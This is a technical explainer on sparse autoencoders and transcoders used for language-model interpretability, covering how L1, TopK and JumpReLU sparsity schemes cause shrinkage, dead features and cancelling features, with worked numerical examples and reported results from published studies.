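# Dead and cancelling features in sparse autoencoders and transcoders: how sparsity penalties cause and prevent them

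## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the quantities a penalty can act on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal state of a larger one to split that state into parts a person can interpret. The larger network, usually a language model, represents each token of text (a word or part of a word) at every layer as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The autoencoder learns a long list of directions in that vector space, called its dictionary, and represents each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts the output of a component of the larger network from that component's input.

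Training often produces two kinds of faulty feature. Dead features stop firing on any input and take no further part in training. Cancelling features fire together and push in opposite directions, so that one removes most of what the other adds. Both problems depend on how the designer enforces sparsity, the requirement that only a few features be active at once.

### More concepts than dimensions

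Single neurons are poor units for explaining a network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation for such neurons combines two hypotheses, both described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024). Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in its vector space. The superposition hypothesis adds that the network uses almost perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions.

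*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in a model small enough to inspect. The model compresses $M$ concepts $c$ into $N < M$ dimensions and is trained to recover them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) restates the model as $x = Wc$ and $c' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The off-diagonal entries of $W^{\top}W$ measure interference, which is how much one concept affects the recovered value of another. With dense inputs, the model gave each of the two most important concepts its own perpendicular dimension and left out the rest. As the concepts became sparser, it represented more of them, even though this caused interference.

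Three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, illustrate why rarity matters. The cosine between any two is −0.5. If one concept is present with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so recovery is perfect. If two concepts are present at that strength, the reading for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. But if each concept occurs independently on one input in a thousand, two occur together on only about three inputs in a million.

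A sparse dictionary tries to reverse this process by recovering the few directions that produced the vector $x$. Without sparsity the problem has no unique answer, since there are more unknowns than equations. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. No single neuron tracked Arabic script. The underlying feature is the direction that the network itself is assumed to use for a concept, and a dictionary feature may recover it well, badly or not at all.

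### One input from encoder to error

Papers use "activation" both for the network's internal vectors and for the value of a feature. To keep the two apart, the internal vector is the input $x$ in what follows, and "activation" means the value of a feature. For feature $i$, with encoder vector $w_i$, encoder bias $b_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$,

$$z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i, \qquad f_i = \sigma(z_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad r = x - \hat{x}.$$

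The pre-activation $z_i$ can be negative. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ maps the pre-activations to the activations $f_i$, most of which are zero. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its activation, and $r$ is the reconstruction error. Training lowers the squared length of $r$. Many designs also subtract a shared bias from $x$ before encoding and add it back after decoding.

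A feature's encoder and decoder vectors need not be parallel, so *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a feature as the pair. In a replication published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two vectors. His explanation is that the decoder vector approximates the underlying feature, while the encoder vector has to detect it and avoid interference from similar features.

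For example, suppose the input is $x = (2, 0.5)$ and three features each use the same vector for encoding and decoding: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder biases are −0.2, −0.2 and −3, and the decoder bias is zero. The dot products with $x$ are 2, 0.5 and 1.6, so the pre-activations are 1.8, 0.3 and −1.4. ReLU keeps the first two and sets the third to zero. The reconstruction is $(1.8, 0.3)$ and the error is $(0.2, 0.2)$, with squared length 0.08. L0, the number of active features, is 2. L1, the sum of the absolute activations, is 2.1.

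### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

Early sparse autoencoders used the ReLU nonlinearity, $\max(0, z)$. Its weakness is visible in the example, where the bias of −0.2 that silences weak false alarms also subtracts 0.2 from every genuine activation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains this geometrically, with the ReLU's threshold determining both whether a feature fires and the point from which its activation is measured.

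JumpReLU outputs $z$ unchanged if $z$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and zero otherwise, so the threshold controls whether a feature is active without shifting its value when it is. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to sparse autoencoders for language models, with a separate learned threshold for each feature. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same form.

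TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input, normally ranked by signed value, and zeroes the rest. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted it from earlier work to set L0 directly. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) explains that TopK ranks by signed value because a feature with a negative activation would write the opposite of its decoder vector, giving one feature two meanings. Under TopK, a feature's activation depends on other features' pre-activations as well as its own. Gao and colleagues point out that, without an encoder bias, TopK is equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold varies by input so that exactly $k$ features pass. They also call the fixed count "likely suboptimal", since a simple input gets as many features as a complicated one. BatchTopK, one of the variants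 that *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts into a common notation, applies the limit across a batch of inputs instead.

The table continues the example. The JumpReLU row uses zero biases and thresholds of 0.2, 0.2 and 3, so its features fire on the same inputs as the ReLU features.

| Nonlinearity | Activations | Reconstruction | Squared error | L0 | L1 |
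|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.8, 0.3, 0 | (1.8, 0.3) | 0.08 | 2 | 2.1 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | 1.8, 0, 0 | (1.8, 0) | 0.29 | 1 | 1.8 |
| JumpReLU | 2, 0.5, 0 | (2, 0.5) | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

### The transcoder's target

A transcoder uses the same equations with a different target. It is usually trained on an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately. The encoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and the decoder predicts the MLP's output $y$, so the error becomes $r = y - \hat{y}$. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders with this error plus a sparsity penalty. The encoder vector lies in the input space and the decoder vector in the output space, so there is no general reason for the two to be parallel.

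Transcoders are attractive because they describe a computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a transcoder's output is linear in its active features, so a researcher can trace connections from one layer's features to the next by multiplying weights. Connections between SAE features pass through the MLP's nonlinearity, so they depend on the input. Two related architectures use the same parts. The skip transcoder in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) adds a linear shortcut from input to output, and a crosscoder encodes and reconstructs several layers jointly.

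### Where a penalty can enter

The oldest choice is a penalty on activations. Bricken and colleagues minimised the squared error plus $\lambda \sum_i f_i$, the L1 norm of the activations times a coefficient. Dividing every encoder weight and bias by ten and multiplying every decoder vector by ten cuts the L1 term to a tenth without changing the reconstruction or making the activations sparser. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues held the decoder vectors at length one, while Templeton and colleagues multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector. Even with these fixes, L1 penalises the size of an activation as well as its presence, which causes shrinkage (activations smaller than the best reconstruction needs).

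A penalty can also act on pre-activations, which differs most from penalizing activations when a feature is silent. The slope of $\lambda f_i$ with respect to $z_i$ is $\lambda$ while the feature fires and zero while it does not, so L1 pushes active features down and has no effect on silent ones. A function of $z_i$ itself can move a silent feature if its slope is nonzero below the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write L0 as a function of pre-activations, $\lambda \sum_i H(z_i - \theta_i)$, where the step function $H$ is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones. This penalty gives the encoder no gradient because the step is flat on both sides of the jump, and the thresholds are trained only through an approximate gradient in a narrow window around the jump.

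TopK limits the number of active features in the forward pass, so it needs no penalty term. The training loss can be the squared error alone, in which case it doesn't penalize activations for their size.

### Why a silent feature receives no gradient

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to it. For the reconstruction loss $L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ the chain rule gives

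$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\, r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(r \cdot d_i)\,\sigma'(z_i)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = -2\,(r \cdot d_i)\,\sigma'(z_i).$$

If the nonlinearity outputs zero, $f_i = 0$ and the decoder gradient is zero. A small change in the pre-activation leaves the output at zero, so the slope $\sigma'(z_i)$ is also zero, and so are the gradients for the encoder vector and its bias. This holds for all three nonlinearities (for TopK, $\sigma'$ is 1 for the $k$ largest pre-activations and 0 for the rest) and for transcoders, with $y - \hat{y}$ in place of $x - \hat{x}$.

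In the ReLU illustration, feature 1 receives the decoder gradient $-2 \times 1.8 \times (0.2, 0.2) = (-0.72, -0.72)$ and the encoder gradient $-2 \times 0.2 \times (2, 0.5) = (-0.8, -0.2)$. Feature 3 receives no gradient, because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and a small change leaves the feature's pre-activation of −1.4 below zero. Yet its decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ points almost exactly along the error, so an activation of 0.28 would cut the squared error from 0.08 to 0.0016.

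Sparsity requires features to be inactive on some inputs. This does no harm, because training averages gradients over many inputs and a feature still learns from those on which it fires. If it fires on none of them, its own weights stop changing, apart from updates from any momentum left in the optimiser.

A dead feature can still revive when other parameters change. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes features that are dead by ReLU, whose pre-activations are always negative, from features that are dead by TopK, whose pre-activations are sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest. TopK-dead features revive if the pre-activations of their competitors shrink. ReLU-dead features can revive if the shared bias moves, because the bias receives gradient through the live features and shifts every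 pre-activation, including those of dead features.

### Counting dead and rarely firing features

A dead feature is one that fires on none of a stated number of inputs, so the definition depends on that number. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens at the end of training, and Gao and colleagues also used 10 million. Bricken and colleagues looked back over 12,500 training steps of 8,192 vectors each, about 102 million in all, although *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) says they used 10 million. Other papers use far fewer inputs. Simon and colleagues evaluated on 100,000 samples, and *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) counted a feature as dead after 32 steps of 1,024 inputs without firing, or after a single step in toy models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines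 death by a number of optimiser steps, which can be converted to tokens only if the batch size is known.

Death rates measured over different windows are not comparable, because a live but rare feature may not fire during a short window. If a feature fires independently on each input with probability $p$, the chance that it does not fire on any of $N$ inputs is $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$. The table illustrates this formula for two live features.

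| Window | Inputs | Counted as dead if it fires once per million | Once per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* | 32,768 | 97% | 99.7% |
| Simon and colleagues | 100,000 | 90% | 99% |
| Gao and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues | 10 million | 0.005% | 37% |
| Bricken and colleagues | 102 million | practically 0 | 0.004% |

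Real firings come in clusters (an Arabic document contains many Arabic tokens), which makes long gaps between firings more likely than the formula implies. The exact definition of "dead" also matters. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called a feature dead if it fired on fewer than one token in 10 million, and measured this on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A feature that fires once in those 10.24 million tokens is still below the limit and counts as dead, which raises the 37% in the table to about 73%.

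The width of the dictionary also affects how many features look dead. Under TopK, the average firing rate is exactly $k$ divided by the number of features. With $k = 32$ and 16 million features, that is two firings per million tokens. On a sample of 100,000 tokens, at least 82% of the features would look dead, even if every feature were in use.

A firing-frequency histogram gives more information than a single rate. Its horizontal axis is the fraction of tokens on which a feature fires, on a logarithmic scale, and its vertical axis is the number of features at each frequency. Features that never fired can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, so they must be counted separately. The lowest frequency the plot can show is one firing in the whole sample, so a larger sample extends it to the left. Bricken and colleagues found two peaks for one of their dictionaries, near $10^{-7}$ and near $10^{-5}$.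 Almost all features in the higher-frequency group were interpretable, and almost none in the lower-frequency group were. They named the lower group the ultralow density cluster and thought it was an artefact of training. Gao and colleagues saw a single, roughly bell-shaped peak, but their sample of 15 million tokens was barely large enough to show a peak at $10^{-7}$, and their training method acted on any feature that had been silent for 10 million tokens.

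Rarely firing features can therefore be wasted without counting towards the death rate. Nanda's replication had no dead features, but more than half of its features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and these had nearly identical encoder vectors. On one input, 95% of them fired together. However, a low firing frequency alone does not show that a feature is wasted, since some concepts are rare.

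### What the two failures cost

Dead features reduce a dictionary's capacity. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of features were dead in a dictionary of 1 million, 35% in one of 4 million and 65% in one of 34 million. Gao and colleagues reported up to 90% dead features and substantially worse reconstruction without countermeasures; with countermeasures, 7% were dead in their largest dictionary. Simon and colleagues point out that if 70% of a 32,000-feature dictionary is dead, at most 9,600 concepts can have their own feature, and the remaining features may have to mix several concepts, which is the problem the dictionary was meant to solve.

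Cancelling features are active on the same input and have decoder contributions that largely undo each other, which makes the active features harder to interpret. Suppose two features have decoder vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and activations 5 and 4. Together they contribute $(1, 0)$, which the first could supply alone with an activation of 1. Using the pair instead raises L1 from 1 to 9 but L0 only from 1 to 2, so a penalty on activation magnitude penalizes it far more heavily than a penalty on the number of active features. Someone reading the list of active features would see two strong concepts where the network's vector contains a weak trace of one. Deleting the second feature to test its effect would raise the contribution along this direction from 1 to 5.

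## How an L1 penalty on activations shrinks features and removes some of them

The L1 penalty that Bricken and colleagues used, with coefficient $\lambda$, removes weak activations, as intended. It also shrinks strong ones, and it can stop a feature from activating before it has learned anything useful. A calculation with a single feature explains most of this behaviour.

### One feature on one input

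Suppose an input contains one underlying feature, a direction $u$ of length one with strength $a$, and a dictionary feature has exactly this direction as its decoder vector. An activation $f \ge 0$ gives the loss

$$L(f) = (a - f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

The slope, $-2(a - f) + \lambda$, is zero at $f = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, that value is negative, which ReLU does not allow, and the loss is lowest at zero. The best activation is therefore

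$$f^* = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2).$$

The loss is $a^2$ when the feature is silent and $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$ when it fires at $f^*$, so firing lowers the loss by $(a - \lambda/2)^2$. Statisticians call the rule for choosing $f^*$ soft thresholding.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example with $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$. The feature could reconstruct the input perfectly, but the loss is lowest, at 0.75, when it reconstructs 1/2. Perfect reconstruction would give a loss of 1, the same as when the feature is inactive. The table shows the rule for other values of $a$, again with $\lambda = 1$.

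| Strength $a$ | Best activation | Share of true strength | Loss saved by firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 83% | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 95% | 90.25 |

Every surviving activation loses the same amount, $\lambda/2$, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength.

The threshold is $\lambda/2$ only if the loss uses the plain squared error. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) divides the squared error by the number of dimensions $n$, which makes the threshold $cn/2$ for a coefficient $c$. In 512 dimensions, its coefficient of 0.002 subtracts 0.512 from every activation, as $\lambda = 1.024$ would in the formula above. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) halves the squared error, so its threshold equals the coefficient. Doubling every input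 vector has the same effect on which features survive as halving $\lambda$.

A feature whose strength on an input is below $\lambda/2$ is zero on that input. The feature dies if its strength doesn't exceed $\lambda/2$ on any input. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a set of short research notes, gives results for dictionaries of 131,072 features trained at three values of $\lambda$. Dividing the reported L1 by the reported L0 gives the approximate average size of an active feature.

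| Trained on | $\lambda$ | L0 | L1 / L0 | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, one-layer model | 2 | 99.6 | 0.17 | 0.031 |
| | 5 | 38.7 | 0.30 | 0.066 |
| | 10 | 20.1 | 0.35 | 0.131 |
| MLP, four-layer model | 2 | 264.0 | 0.36 | 0.068 |
| | 5 | 69.9 | 0.81 | 0.125 |
| | 10 | 26.5 | 1.49 | 0.185 |
| Residual stream, four-layer model | 2 | 81.6 | 0.37 | 0.095 |
| | 5 | 33.2 | 0.58 | 0.163 |
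| | 10 | 8.7 | 1.44 | 0.255 |

A larger L1 penalty pushes each activation down, but the average nonzero activation rises because the weakest activations fall to zero and drop out of the average. L0, the number of features active on an input, fell by a factor of five to ten, while Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of features were dead under this training recipe. A penalty can therefore make a dictionary much sparser on each input without leaving many features dead.

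### A decoder that points the wrong way

At the start of training, decoder vectors usually point in random directions. If the angle between the decoder vector $d$ and the underlying feature is $\theta$, the loss becomes

$$\lVert a u - f d \rVert^2 + \lambda f = a^2 - 2 f a\cos\theta + f^2 + \lambda f,$$

and the best activation is $\max(0,\; a\cos\theta - \lambda/2)$. Firing lowers the loss only if $a\cos\theta$ exceeds $\lambda/2$.

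In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given one is typically about $1/\sqrt{512} = 0.044$. If a strong underlying feature has $a = 10$ and the penalty is $\lambda = 1$, the product $a\cos\theta$ is then 0.44, just below the threshold of 0.5, so firing raises the loss. The same dictionary feature would reduce the loss by 90.25 if it pointed in the direction of the underlying feature. About 13% of random directions reach the required cosine of 0.05. Doubling $\lambda$ raises the required cosine to 0.1, which only about 1% reach.

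In a full dictionary, the relevant quantity is the dot product of $d_i$ with the error that the other features leave behind. A feature can therefore fail the test because another feature already explains most of the same concept. (If two underlying features often occur together, the penalty can also make one dictionary feature take over part of another's work, an effect called absorption.)

While feature $i$ fires, the derivative of the total loss with respect to its pre-activation $z_i$ is $\lambda - 2\, r \cdot d_i$. If $r \cdot d_i$ is less than $\lambda/2$, the next gradient descent step lowers the encoder bias and weakens the feature's response to similar inputs. Enough such steps make the pre-activation negative on every input, and the ReLU then passes no gradient. Chaudhry and colleagues call this feature starvation.

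The decoder gradient, $-2 f_i r$, helps the feature survive. It turns the decoder vector towards the error, and hence towards an underlying feature that the dictionary does not yet represent. The feature survives if the decoder vector turns far enough before the encoder stops activating the feature.

### Frequency and the timing of the penalty

If the underlying feature appears on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the average loss in the one-feature case is $p\,L(f)$. Wright and Sharkey point out that the factor $p$ scales the loss curve without moving its minimum. In this idealised case, whether a feature can survive depends on its strength, its alignment and $\lambda$, while its frequency determines how fast it learns. With batches of 4,096 inputs, a concept that occurs once in 10,000 inputs appears about 4,096 times in 10,000 training steps, while one that occurs once in a million appears about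 41 times.

This is why $\lambda$ is raised gradually. In the illustration above, the randomly placed feature passes the test as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.88. If $\lambda$ rises linearly from 0 to 1, the feature has the first 88% of the ramp to improve its cosine from 0.044 to 0.05. Once it is well aligned, it needs a strength of little more than 0.5 to survive, and its strength is 10. A rare concept gets fewer updates in the same period, so a ramp long enough for common features may be too short for rare ones.

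In its April 2024 recipe, Anthropic started $\lambda$ at zero and raised it to its final value over the first 5% of training, or 10,000 of the default 200,000 steps. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on synthetic data, uses a much longer ramp for its L1 autoencoders, raising the coefficient over the first third of training. An automatic tuner then adjusts the coefficient to reach a chosen L0. The recipe has no auxiliary loss for dead features.

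Timing matters even more if the penalty depends on a feature's history. Chaudhry and colleagues multiply each feature's L1 penalty by its own weight, between 0.01 and 10, which their formula makes larger for features with a low average activation. In their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a feature whose average was 1% of the reference level would get a weight of 10 and face a threshold ten times as high. A feature that started badly could then never recover, so they keep the penalty uniform for the first 4,000 steps. (In their discussion they describe the weights the other way round, as heavier on frequently active features, which contradicts the formula.)

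A concept's frequency indirectly affects whether its feature survives, because real encoders sometimes fire by mistake. Suppose only a share $q$ of a feature's firings are on inputs that contain the concept, and the rest do nothing to reduce the error. While the activations are still small, training raises the encoder bias on average only if $q\,a\cos\theta$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. Rare concepts tend to have a lower $q$ because more inputs lack the concept, which gives the feature more chances to fire by mistake.

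Wright and Sharkey found that shrinkage also depended on how frequently a feature was active, contrary to their formula. They fine-tuned trained autoencoders without the penalty and measured how much each feature's scale grew. As the formula predicts, weak features needed larger corrections, with a correlation of −0.71 between the size of the correction and the logarithm of activation strength. But the correlation with the logarithm of frequency, which they had expected to be zero, was 0.79, and it was still 0.65 after controlling for strength. Frequent, weak features had shrunk the most. Wright and Sharkey considered noise from false alarms as a separate cause of low activations, but that would affect rare features most, and their fine-tuning could not correct it.

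### Small activations with large decoders

The derivation so far assumes decoder vectors of length one, the restriction that stops training from evading the penalty by rescaling. If the decoder instead has length $m$ and contributes $c = mf$ to the reconstruction, the loss is

$$(a - c)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{m}\, c.$$

A longer decoder therefore acts like a smaller $\lambda$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, increasing $m$ from 1 to 10 raises the contribution from 0.5 to 0.95 and lowers the loss from 0.75 to 0.0975. The threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so the penalty no longer removes activations between those values. As $m$ grows without limit, the penalty approaches zero.

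Chaudhry and colleagues keep every decoder vector at length one by rescaling the vectors after each training step. In April 2024, Anthropic instead let the lengths vary and weighted the penalty by them:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

In the one-feature case this penalty is $\lambda c$ for any $m$, so lengthening the decoder vector does not reduce it. The two repairs have the same best solutions, but training takes a different path to them. Any dictionary trained with the weighted penalty can be converted to one with unit-length decoder vectors by dividing each decoder vector by its length and multiplying the corresponding encoder vector and bias by that length. This leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged.

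Anthropic believed that this was its most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*. The new recipe left fewer than 1% of features dead, counted over 10 million samples, without resampling or ghost gradients (two methods of reviving dead features). It worked for dictionaries of up to several million features. But the recipe also added the gradual increase in $\lambda$, a new initialisation and a standard scale for the data, and Anthropic had not tested every change separately. The weighting also did not prevent dead features in larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues used it for their largest dictionary, and most of the features in it were dead.

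### Measuring shrinkage

Wright and Sharkey trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In the first five layers, the reconstruction was on average 84% to 89% as long as the input. The layer with the lowest average, 84.5%, also had the most dead features, 422 of 2,048 over a dataset of 100 million tokens. The last layer averaged 99.5% and had six dead features. All six dictionaries had the same L1 coefficient, so a fixed threshold would produce this pattern if the signals in some layers were weaker. But the layers also differ in other ways, and six dictionaries are too few to separate the causes.

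The length of the reconstruction is an imperfect measure, because errors in direction shorten it too. Suppose a decoder vector has a cosine of 0.9 with an underlying feature of strength 10. The best activation without any penalty is 9, so the reconstruction is 90% as long as the input even though the L1 penalty played no part. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem by measuring

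$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}.$$

Multiplying all reconstructions by $1/\gamma$ minimises the squared error. In the example, $\gamma$ is 1 without a penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the activation falls to 8.5, the length ratio to 0.85 and $\gamma$ to 0.94. The paper found $\gamma$ below 1 for autoencoders with an L1 penalty in both a one-layer language model and Pythia-2.8B. In the one-layer model, $\gamma$ fell further as $\lambda$ rose.

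Chaudhry and colleagues report that an L1 autoencoder on Pythia-70M, at an L0 of 22, produced reconstructions about 25% smaller in magnitude than its inputs. Part of this loss may come from errors in direction. By the same measure, a TopK autoencoder without a magnitude penalty lost about 5% at an L0 of 128.

Shrinkage is partly reversible after training. Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, gave each feature a scaling factor, and trained the factors and the decoder without the penalty. This cut the squared error by about 9% and removed 24% of the increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text) caused by replacing the model's own vectors with reconstructions. Training only the scaling factors and the decoder bias cut the error by 6% and removed 16% of the increase in perplexity. When they let the encoder change as well, the activations stopped being sparse.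 Features that were already dead or almost dead hardly changed, as one would expect, since multiplying an activation of zero has no effect.

Correcting feature magnitudes doesn't fully repair an L1 autoencoder, because the penalty also affects the directions that features learn. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* compares L1 autoencoders with Gated ones, which apply the sparsity penalty only to the part of the encoder that decides whether a feature fires. In one experiment, the paper freezes the encoder and decoder directions of a trained L1 autoencoder and learns a new scale and offset for each feature. This removes the shrinkage but closes only a small part of the reconstruction gap between the L1 and Gated autoencoders. The paper attributes the rest of the gap to the Gated autoencoder's better directions.

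A penalty on magnitudes can also make the most important features depend less on chance, at least in models where a few directions have very large values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how many of a dictionary's 50 most important features reappear when training starts from a different random seed. For ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, 95–100% reappeared in every model tested. For a Gated autoencoder on GPT-2, only 11% did, and adding a penalty on the magnitudes raised this to 98%. L0 increased slightly, from 56.8 to 59.9, and the unexplained share of the variance fell from 0.157 to 0.146. When a weaker version of the penalty acted only on the parameters that set magnitudes, 89% of the features reappeared, compared with 10% when it acted only through the shared encoder.

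### The ultralow-density cluster

The L1 penalty may also explain the ultralow density cluster, the group of rarely firing features with nearly identical encoder vectors in Neel Nanda's replication. Nanda found that their encoder direction was the same across random seeds, while their decoder vectors looked random. He could not find a meaning for the shared direction.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) reported that the rare features put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active throughout the dataset. Other features put similar weight on these neurons but also have large weights elsewhere. Anthropic hypothesized that the rare features had never developed a useful decoder direction, so whenever one fired, the gradient pushed its activation down, which over time removed its weights on all the other neurons.

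The shared direction arises because Bricken and colleagues subtracted the decoder bias from the input before encoding it. After the subtraction, a neuron whose activation is always close to zero has a nearly constant value, such as −0.1. An encoder weight of 0.5 on that neuron then adds −0.05 to the pre-activation on every input, as a negative bias would.

The gradient formula agrees with this account. For a useless feature, $r \cdot d_i$ is close to zero on average, so each firing changes the encoder vector by a step proportional to $-\lambda(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}})$. On the nearly constant neurons, this step has the same direction for every useless feature, whatever the random seed. The decoder gradient is proportional to the activation, so a feature that fires rarely and weakly receives little gradient to move it from its random starting direction. A feature is updated only when it fires,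 so it dies more slowly as it fires less often. That would explain why these features still fired, though extremely rarely, when training ended.

Anthropic concluded that the cluster was simply a result of the L1 penalty "killing off features before they find a useful direction". It asked readers to treat this informal note like preliminary results at a lab meeting, though it said that experiments on larger models had confirmed some of the implications. The explanation for the shared direction applies only to encoders that first subtract the decoder bias, a step Anthropic's April 2024 recipe no longer included.

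### A penalty that levels off

If shrinkage comes from penalising strong activations, a penalty that stops growing should avoid it. In the same February 2024 notes, Anthropic replaced L1 with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(B f).$$

Near zero, this penalty has slope $A$, like an L1 penalty with $\lambda = A$. For large activations it levels off at $A/B$, where its slope is almost zero. With $A = 1$ and $B = 5$, an underlying feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9999, compared with 0.5 under L1, while a feature of strength 0.4 still gets an activation of zero.

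The autoencoders recovered more of the language model's performance at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret. Many more features fired frequently than under L1, and the most frequent ones fired on over 10% of inputs. Neither varying $A$ and $B$ over a wide range nor making small changes to the architecture solved the problem, and Anthropic set the method aside.

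The shape of the tanh penalty suggests a reason. A feature with an activation of 10 on a tenth of all inputs adds an average of 1 to the loss under L1 with $\lambda = 1$, but only 0.02 under the tanh penalty above, which therefore does much less to discourage strong, frequent features. Anthropic considered a similar idea, that L1 works partly because it penalises strong activations. It rejected the simplest version, in which only the total downward pressure matters, because a large enough tanh penalty should then have removed the frequent features, but they remained.

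Four months later, Anthropic compared L1 autoencoders with Gated and TopK autoencoders, which also avoid shrinkage, and counted their frequent features.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Features firing on over 1% of inputs | Over 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

At the lower cut-off, both alternatives had far more high-frequency features than L1, but a blind rating of 100 features found no clear difference in interpretability. A TopK run with $k = 100$ looked worse, with dozens of features that fired on more than one token in ten and seemed mostly uninterpretable. Anthropic inferred from these other methods, without new tanh runs, that its tanh result may have been less of a problem than it had thought, at least for large dictionaries with a low L0. It returned to tanh in *Circuits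 Updates* (January 2025), combining it with JumpReLU.

### Death rates at different values of λ

The survival condition implies that more features should die as $\lambda$ rises. Recent papers offer little direct evidence of this in plain L1 autoencoders. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), raising the coefficient from 0.4 to 1.8 for a dictionary of 8,192 features on Pythia-160M lowered L0 from about 160 to 23 and explained variance from 0.75 to 0.53. These runs included an auxiliary loss on dead features, so they cannot show how many features the penalty alone would have killed.

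Chaudhry and colleagues ran the closest test, using a method that combines the weighted L1 penalty with a small penalty on squared activations. In the one-feature case, the squared penalty shrinks activations slightly but leaves the survival threshold unchanged. On Llama 3.1 8B, they varied only the L1 coefficient. The table gives their death rates next to those of TopK without an auxiliary loss. A feature counted as dead if it did not fire during a window of 10,000 training steps.

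| Model and dictionary size | Approximate L0 | Dead, weighted L1 | Dead, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 features | 128 | 39% | 80% |
| | 64 | 45% | 80% |
| | 32 | 55% | 88% |
| Pythia-70M, 4,096 features | 128 | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| | 32 | 1.3% | 13.9% |
| | 16 | 6.6% | 2.3% |

On Llama, a larger coefficient meant both a lower L0 and more dead features, as the derivation predicts, but on Pythia the death rate did not rise steadily with the coefficient. The weighted penalty gave lower death rates, but at an L0 of about 32 on Llama it explained only 20% of the variance, compared with 51% for TopK.

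*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) applied an L1 penalty to a language model's own neurons during training. At a coefficient of 0.00002, more than 30% of feed-forward neurons were dead, and the share rose steadily with larger coefficients. A neuron counted as dead if it was silent for one training step of about a million tokens, so the count would include some useful neurons that rarely fire. These neurons are also trained to predict text instead of reconstructing a vector, so the result is better evidence that an L1 penalty can silence units than of how many features it would silence in an autoencoder.

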